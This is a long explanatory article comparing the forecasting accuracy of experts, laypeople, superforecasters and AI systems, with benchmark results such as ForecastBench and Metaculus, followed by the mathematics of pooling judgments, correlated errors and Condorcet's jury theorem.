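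Comparing this with the laypeople's 59% is unfair because the market pooled many traders' opinions, while 59% is the accuracy of a typical individual, and the two groups judged different studies. The psychologists in Bowen's comparison were also researchers, but individually they did worse than if they had given every study a 50% chance. The 21-study market also seems to have been unusually successful. In Evans and colleagues' collection, the correlation with whether studies replicated was 0.54 for market prices and 0.47 for average survey answers.

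Information about the original study may matter more than who is judging it. Bowen predicted replications with a formula that used only the size of the original effect, and it scored 0.23, better than the psychologists' 0.31. The formula had an unfair advantage because Bowen fitted it to the replication results, which the psychologists hadn't seen. But the laypeople's improvement from 59% to 67% also suggests that a few facts about the evidence can help people predict much better.

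When experts and non-experts have judged the same claims, experts have been only slightly more accurate. The Stockholm School of Economics reports in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* that non-experts predicted which claims would hold up almost as well as experts did. The claims came from preprints, which are papers released before other scientists have reviewed them. Because the pandemic was new, the experts had less past research to draw on than they would have had for an established topic.

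## Skilled generalists, domain experts and AI systems

Credentials are a poor way to find the most accurate people in a well-informed group, so some organisations choose forecasters by their track record instead. The best-known are the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, who forecast on many subjects, including ones they have no training in. They clearly beat the public, but their lead over domain experts is much less certain. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the superforecasters.

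### How long the superforecasters' lead lasted

After each year of the IARPA tournament, the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the following year. People who come top in one year have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so they tend to do less well the next year, an effect called regression to the mean.

If forecasters' accuracy is normally distributed, the top 2% in one year average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The next year, the same people should average 2.42 × r, where r is the correlation between accuracy in the two years. If accuracy were all luck, r would be 0 and they would fall back to the mean. With r = 0.4, roughly the figure for the volunteers in IARPA's later tournament, they would average 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 83% of forecasters.

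The superforecasters instead became more accurate, according to a 2017 paper by Mellers and others. Yagudin quotes it in the discussion of Leech and Yagudin's 2022 review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Skill must explain part of the improvement, but the elite teams may have helped too, since they gave superforecasters much better colleagues to learn from.

Superforecasters were still more accurate than the public in 2024, nine years after the tournament ended. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public to forecast the same 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 on the halved scale, compared with 0.121 for the public's, even though an average of only 8 superforecasters answered each question, against 49 members of the public. Some of the gap probably reflects effort,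 because the superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions in the second half, while each member of the public answered 20 questions in an hour.

### The 30% claim

Superforecasters have a reputation for beating US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to secret information. The claim began with a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius. The 2017 paper by Mellers and others repeated it and cited an evaluation by Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues.

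That evaluation compared an internal prediction market for intelligence analysts with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method of combining forecasts. The method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, so the evaluation didn't test superforecasters separately. The method gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better test results, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

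Leech and Yagudin also described the result as a win for superforecasters at first. A reader, Tim Oliver, objected, and Yagudin initially defended the description, but he and Leech then changed it. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions, later confirmed that the evaluation had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

The result also depended heavily on how the project combined its forecasts.

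| Good Judgment Project forecast | Compared with the intelligence analysts |
|---|---|
| Best weighted pool | About 30% more accurate |
| Prediction market | About equally accurate |
| Plain average | Notably less accurate |

When both groups used a market, the analysts did about as well as the volunteers. The analysts' market seems to have been thinly traded, which makes prices less accurate. A weighted pool of the analysts' forecasts might have removed much of the 30% gap. The evaluators chose the project's best method after seeing the results, which could have exaggerated its lead, but several other methods were within 2% of it.

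The analysts weren't necessarily experts on the questions either. One commenter on the review, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, points out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. The commenter also cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret, so access to classified reports could sometimes make forecasts worse.

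Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies comparing skilled forecasters with experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. The other studies had too few experts to make a good pooled forecast, or their experts had aims besides accuracy.

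### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to discuss threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

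The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference were real, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst only about 55% of the time.

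The educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Experts and superforecasters therefore shared something that most of the public lacked, whether knowledge, practice with probabilities or a willingness to spend months on the questions.

Yet individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Leech and Yagudin had been 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

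The two groups did differ in their forecasts about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
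| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the outcomes were independent, would make the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the outcomes weren't independent. Language models were improving quickly at almost everything, so anyone who underestimated the general trend would probably have missed all four.

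Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI results alone can't show whether the experts understood their field better or were just more optimistic about technology.

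The correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The best forecasters' views therefore don't support either side in the disagreement over whether AI will cause a catastrophe. This is a limited test, because the participants were similar in accuracy and many of the questions had little to do with catastrophes.

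More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Later forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things these leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

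Some of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
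| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

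Task length here means how long the task would take a person. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's, and the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. Most of the panel therefore missed by even more.

The mistake was partly mathematical. Todd had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will be 32% after two years. Someone who sees the first two-point rise and expects the same rise every six months will predict 10%.

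Progress also sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

AI researchers made a very large error in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

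Company leaders may have done better because they see new models before anyone else. They also have a financial interest in predicting fast progress, and probably would have predicted it even without this early access. Like households that always expect high inflation, people who always expect rapid progress look accurate when it happens. A longer period with both fast and slow progress would be a better test.

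Optimistic forecasts about AI were not all correct. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### When subject knowledge beats general skill

Subject knowledge gives the clearest advantage when it includes information missing from the past record, as it probably did for the specialists who forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

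Generalists often start from how frequently similar things have happened before. This works well in the many cases where little changes, but badly when the rate of change itself is changing. The tendency for little to change may be why superforecasters were less wrong than experts about carbon capture. Leech and Yagudin suggested in 2022 that machine learning might be a case where the rate of change is changing, because people who don't understand how models work can't easily predict how they will improve with more computing power. They put a 40% probability on their suggestion that expertise could bring large gains in such fields.

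Forecasts about AI since then give their suggestion a little support. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the four outcomes from the 2022 tournament and in Todd's review. But the conference researchers, who surely understood machine learning, misjudged the date of the mathematical breakthrough by almost 30 years. Expert knowledge helped with the direction of the forecasts but did not make them accurate.

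An organisation can also look for people who have both domain expertise and forecasting skill. Leech and Yagudin were 33% confident that expertise, basic forecasting training and a willingness to forecast regularly were enough to match the best forecasters. The commenter who discussed the intelligence analysts similarly saw tournaments mainly as a better way to find real experts than looking for a PhD.

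### ForecastBench

Since 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute has compared forecasts by people and by large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Karger and colleagues designed its test, ForecastBench, to use only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A model's training data may cover past events, so asking it to "predict" them may test only its memory.

Every two weeks, the researchers release a new set of questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest from databases of things such as share prices and protests. A typical database question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

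The table gives the first results, from July 2024, as Brier scores on the halved scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of 17 models on the questions that people also answered.

| | Database questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median forecast) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
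| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Overall, the best model was about as accurate as the public, but it was better on database questions and worse on market questions. Some market questions had no answer yet, so the researchers scored those forecasts by how close they were to the latest market price, which favours forecasters who stay near the crowd's opinion.

Models were especially bad at questions that combined two events, such as whether the stock market would reach a record and the economy would enter a recession. The best model scored 0.130 on these questions. Karger and colleagues didn't ask people the combined questions, but estimated that superforecasters would have scored 0.076 or better by multiplying their forecasts for the two events.

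More capable models forecast better. The researchers compared models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The correlation was −0.68, so the higher-rated of two random models would forecast more accurately about 74% of the time. This is close to the correlation between long sets of cognitive tests and forecasting error in people. Ability varied widely in both cases. The models included old ones, such as GPT-3.5, as well as the best of 2024, and the correlation would probably have been weaker among only the leading models.

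Newer models have kept improving. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 compared with the superforecasters' 0.081. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

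Early in 2026, the gap was 0.017. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the two systems tied for second place. xAI let its model search the web and averaged eight forecasts from it. Cassi AI's system broke each question into smaller ones, looked for recent news and combined forecasts from several models. The trend now pointed to equal accuracy in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

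### Equal accuracy in July 2026

In July 2026, a few months earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results can't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a small difference may be too hard to detect.

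By October, the best AI system had almost exactly the same score as the superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the figures on ForecastBench's newer scale,

Brier index = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the Brier score on the halved scale after the adjustment for difficulty. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and being certain and right every time gives 100.

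| | Brier index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Public | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary language models | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

Harford notes that all of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100. But nobody could score 100 on events that are truly uncertain, so the best possible forecaster might not be very far ahead. The gap between the best system and ordinary models also shows how much the search tools and averaging matter.

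People had expected AI to take longer. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. These forecasts could still prove accurate, because beating a score is harder than matching it. This time the superforecasters expected AI to succeed sooner than the AI experts did, perhaps because forecasting is the subject they know best. The straight-line trend was off by only four months on when AI would match the superforecasters.

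### Was the comparison fair?

Good Judgment disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. Comparing the two groups requires an estimate of how hard each set of questions was, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

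Good Judgment also says, only partly correctly, that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they usually work in teams. In Karger and colleagues' study, they spent about half of the nine days seeing each other's forecasts and discussing the questions. But they couldn't keep updating for months as new information came in, as they could in a normal tournament.

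ForecastBench favoured people by using the median forecast of several superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing this median with a single model was unfair to the model. The objection is weaker than it was in 2025 because the leading AI systems now average several forecasts too. But if the superforecasters' median is only as accurate as the best system, a typical individual superforecaster is probably less accurate than that system.

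Some superforecasters in the February survey pointed out that if enough systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually pass any threshold by luck. Cassi's system had been near the top since early 2026, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its rank.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which would test people and current AI systems on the same questions. In October, Harford reported that the institute was still collecting human forecasts. Good Judgment argues that another single round would soon be out of date too, and would prefer a continuous contest on questions chosen by decision-makers.

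### Copied market prices

ForecastBench gives its forecasters a recent price for each market question, so a system could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders if they differ a lot. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved its Brier score by almost 0.01.

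The important question is whether a system adds anything to the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions, using the benchmark's own adjustment:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The market's figure comes from prices on the day forecasts were due. The forecasters saw prices from ten days earlier, which were slightly less accurate.

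Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system (adjusted score −0.0220) came closest. Other people had already singled out these two, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and each then beats the market by more than chance would easily explain. The table shows index scores on market questions in August 2026.

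| | Brier index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown prices | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown prices | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The objection about copying therefore holds for most AI systems. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models were barely better than always forecasting 50%. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. But copying can't explain why Cassi's system did better than the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts, so comparing them with Cassi's system is fairer than the objection suggests.

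Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had an easier or harder mix of questions than the AI systems. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The bigger problem is that there were only 57 questions, so their true score could plausibly be anywhere from −0.035 to −0.002, a range that includes Cassi's score.

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions, with an index score of 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on the market's accuracy across all the questions so far, and the market was less accurate on the newer questions.

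### People and AI on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, so the AI systems are not compared with old human forecasts. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

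| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither of the last two. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026, so the AI team could have been slightly better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, a near tie.

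The best individual people still ranked above the best AI systems. When Wilson ranked people and AI systems individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so the tie depended on choosing the best systems.

This evidence is stronger than the ForecastBench result because it doesn't rely on estimates of how difficult the questions were. The two tests use different people, questions and scoring rules, but in both, the best AI systems are about as accurate as a team of very good forecasters.

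AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

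De Neufville now thinks that people often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. One system read the official results in Amharic to answer a question about an election in Ethiopia. AI systems' advantage here is in effort as much as in reasoning. Effort was among the strongest predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

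Superforecasters may still have an edge over AI systems in forecasting interest rates. The Financial Times tested an AI system on decisions by the US central bank from November 2024 onwards, and it did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For instance, they gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had been below 90%. This success is weak evidence, because moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves a halved Brier score by only 0.006. The same move would have worsened the score by much more if the bank had left rates alone.

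AI systems seem weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the best superforecasters were still ahead.

AI systems, like people, also struggle to forecast AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That September, OpenAI published a solution found by its agents.

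## How pooling opinions changes accuracy

The average of many people's answers is usually more accurate than a typical person's answer, because some of their mistakes cancel out. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at an English agricultural fair in which about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, report that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the true weight of 1,198. The average individual's error was much larger. But pooling can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as the public's underestimate of COVID-19 infections.

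### Which errors cancel

Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error is the sum of a bias b, which everyone shares, and an individual error with standard deviation σ. The individual errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of the group's average is then

b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The expected squared error of the average is b², from the shared bias that averaging leaves unchanged, plus the variance of the average of the individual errors. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides this total by n². As n grows, the expected squared error falls towards b² + ρσ².

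The table compares an invented panel of experts with two invented crowds. The experts' errors are more correlated because they have read the same research.

| | b | σ | ρ | Squared error, one person | Squared error, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 laypeople, large shared bias | 5 | 12 | 0.05 | 169 | 32.3 |
| 1,000 laypeople, small shared bias | 1 | 12 | 0.05 | 145 | 8.3 |

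In both crowds, the individual laypeople are far less accurate than the experts, but the crowd with the small bias is more accurate than the panel. With these numbers, 1,000 laypeople are more accurate than the ten experts whenever their shared bias is below about 3.2. Sixteen laypeople are enough if the bias is 1, but no number is enough if it is 5, because the squared bias alone is 25. Adding experts to the panel wouldn't help much, since even an unlimited number would have an error of 14.8.

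The formula applies to the mean, but the median is safer when a few people give absurd answers. If one person in Galton's crowd had guessed a million pounds, the mean would have risen by about 1,250 pounds and the median would hardly have moved. Dietrich and List point out that the mean is also easier to manipulate, because anyone who thinks the group's answer is too low can raise it by exaggerating.

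Either method can give a group answers that contradict each other. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's workforce, its output per worker and its GDP. Each expert's figures are consistent, but multiplying the median estimates of 26 million workers and €106,000 per worker gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. One solution is to pool only the estimates of workforce and output per worker, and calculate GDP from them.

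### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

A group with correlated errors is only as good as a smaller group with independent ones. The size of that smaller group is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten experts in the example are equivalent to 2.7 independent experts, and the 1,000 laypeople are equivalent to about 20 independent laypeople. The equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the group.

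AI models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI models judged which answer was better in each of 1,133 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten models provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Choosing models from different families or changing the wording of the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

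People's forecasting errors are also correlated. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used data on 6,608 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project and found that three forecasters were all wrong about the same question 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For example, if three people are each wrong 20% of the time, they would all be wrong on 0.8% of questions if their errors were independent, but on about 2.2% at this higher rate. This is probably partly because some events surprise almost everyone.

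Pooling AI forecasts can remove random errors without removing a shared bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a test in which the combined forecasts of 12 models were about as accurate as those of 925 people. The models' forecasts were too high on average, as if they shared a tendency to answer "yes", and averaging them couldn't correct this. The test had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a real difference in accuracy between the models and the people.

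A better procedure can sometimes cancel a shared bias. If AI judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first, a researcher can ask them again with the answers in the opposite order. But swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for long answers, because it doesn't change which answer is longer.

AI could also make people's errors more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that if everyone consults the same three to five models before making a forecast, a large crowd could end up with only about that many independent opinions. This would happen only if the models share biases and people adopt them. People who ignore or correct the models would still make their own errors.

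### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analyzed majority votes on questions with two possible answers. He assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, independently of the others. If that probability is above 50%, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and the chance approaches 100% as the group grows. If it is below 50%, a larger group's majority is more likely to be wrong.

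| Voters | Majority is right, if each is right 55% of the time | Majority is right, if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A small drop in individual accuracy greatly increases the number of voters a group needs for its majority to be equally accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, the majority's accuracy passes 80% with 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, with 71 voters at 55%, and with 1,771 voters at 51%.

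Real voters are never fully independent. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other, but they may still have seen the same evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jury will probably be wrong.

Suppose the available evidence is helpful on 70% of questions and misleading on the other 30%. Each voter is right 70% of the time when it is helpful and 20% of the time when it is misleading, which gives the 55% overall accuracy in the table (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55). But the majority vote of a large group will be right whenever the evidence is helpful and wrong whenever it is misleading, so its accuracy can't rise above 70%. A majority vote of eleven people would already be right about 65% of the time, so adding another thousand voters would raise accuracy by only about five percentage points.

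A small amount of copying can reduce a crowd's accuracy even more. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of copying an opinion leader, and that voters who judge for themselves are right 55% of the time, as is the leader. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the time. That is below half, so a very large crowd will be wrong whenever the leader is. Copying therefore lowers the crowd's accuracy from nearly 100% to 55%, the same as the leader's.

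### Discussion before pooling

Discussion can make individuals more accurate by spreading useful evidence, but it also makes their remaining errors more alike. Suppose a group has a shared bias of 2, and discussion reduces the spread of individual errors from 12 to 6 but raises their correlation from 0.05 to 0.3. The formula gives these squared errors.

| Group size | Without discussion | After discussion |
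|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 40 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 14.8 |

The same discussion would make a committee more accurate but a large crowd less accurate. Pooling a large crowd's opinions already cancels most individual errors, so the crowd gains little when discussion makes those errors smaller and loses more when it makes them more correlated.

This may be one reason the evidence is mixed on whether discussion makes groups more accurate. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers found crowds became less accurate when participants could communicate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites other research in which short group discussions improved collective accuracy, and a 2019 study of politically biased crowds in which social influence made people more accurate and less polarised.

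In the Good Judgment Project, members of the same team could see each other's forecasts. Pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, after adjusting for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. People with the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. Teaching forecasters a common method therefore seems less likely to cause shared errors than showing them each other's answers, although teammates may have been similar from the start.

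Discussion is unlikely to help if everyone starts with the same bias. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) found that people whose group started further from the evidence in one direction later made larger prediction errors. This held in all three versions of the experiment, even after accounting for each person's own starting bias. People in such groups were also more influenced by each other's opinions.

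### Small groups of accurate people

Adding people can make a group less accurate if the newcomers are worse than the existing members. Three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time will have a correct majority 90% of the time. If two people who are right 55% of the time join them, the figure falls to 85%, even though the newcomers are better than chance.

Relying on the single best person is also risky, because nobody else's errors can offset theirs. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. In the invented expert panel, the squared error is 40 for one expert, 19.8 for the average of five, 17.3 for the average of ten and 16.1 for the average of twenty.

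In a 2014 paper on "select crowds", Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick ranked people by their recent accuracy and averaged the answers of the top five. Across 90 existing data sets, this method was accurate in a wide range of situations, whereas averaging everyone and following the best individual each worked well in some situations and badly in others.

David Budescu and Eva Chen (2015) instead chose people by how much they improved the group's forecast. As Atanasov and Himmelstein explain, this "contribution score" compares the accuracy of the pooled forecast with and without a person. Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people's estimates average 110. A fifth person who says 108 moves the average to 109.6, while one who says 80 moves it to 104. The person who says 80 is further from the truth but helps the group more, because their error is in the opposite direction from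 the group's.

A good contribution score on one question could easily be luck, so the score needs to cover many questions. Budescu and Chen tested it on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. Giving more weight to people with good contribution scores was more accurate than taking a plain average or weighting people by their own accuracy.

Selecting skilled forecasters works best when people differ a lot in skill, which is why it helped with the online workers in the button-pressing experiment but not with the academics. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the method of collecting or combining their forecasts.

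### Diversity and ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a random group can outperform a group of the best individuals, who may all think alike, because its members approach a problem in more varied ways. They based this claim, which Page called "diversity trumps ability", on a computer simulation and a theorem.

In the simulation, a problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value, and the aim is to find a point with a high value. Each problem-solver has three step sizes, such as 4, 5 and 12. They try each step in turn, move whenever it leads to a higher value, and stop when none of the three does. Group members take turns, each starting from the best point found so far, and the group stops when no member can improve on it.

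In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with values from 1 to 100 and step sizes from 1 to 12. Groups of the nine best individuals reached an average value of 92.5, while random groups of nine reached 94.8. The random group did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

The group of the best individuals does worse than the random group because its members' methods overlap. On one of the circles, the nine best individuals had only five different step sizes between them. Nine random individuals would have about 11 of the 12 possible step sizes on average, so they are much less likely to get stuck.

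The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation in 2014. The theorem assumes that no individual always finds the best answer, but that everyone in the pool working together always does. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* illustrates this with a pool of six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six at least once, and a group containing all six always succeeds. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty gives fifty copies of the best individual, who all get stuck in the same places. The random group therefore wins, but an employer choosing among real applicants could not hire fifty copies of one person.

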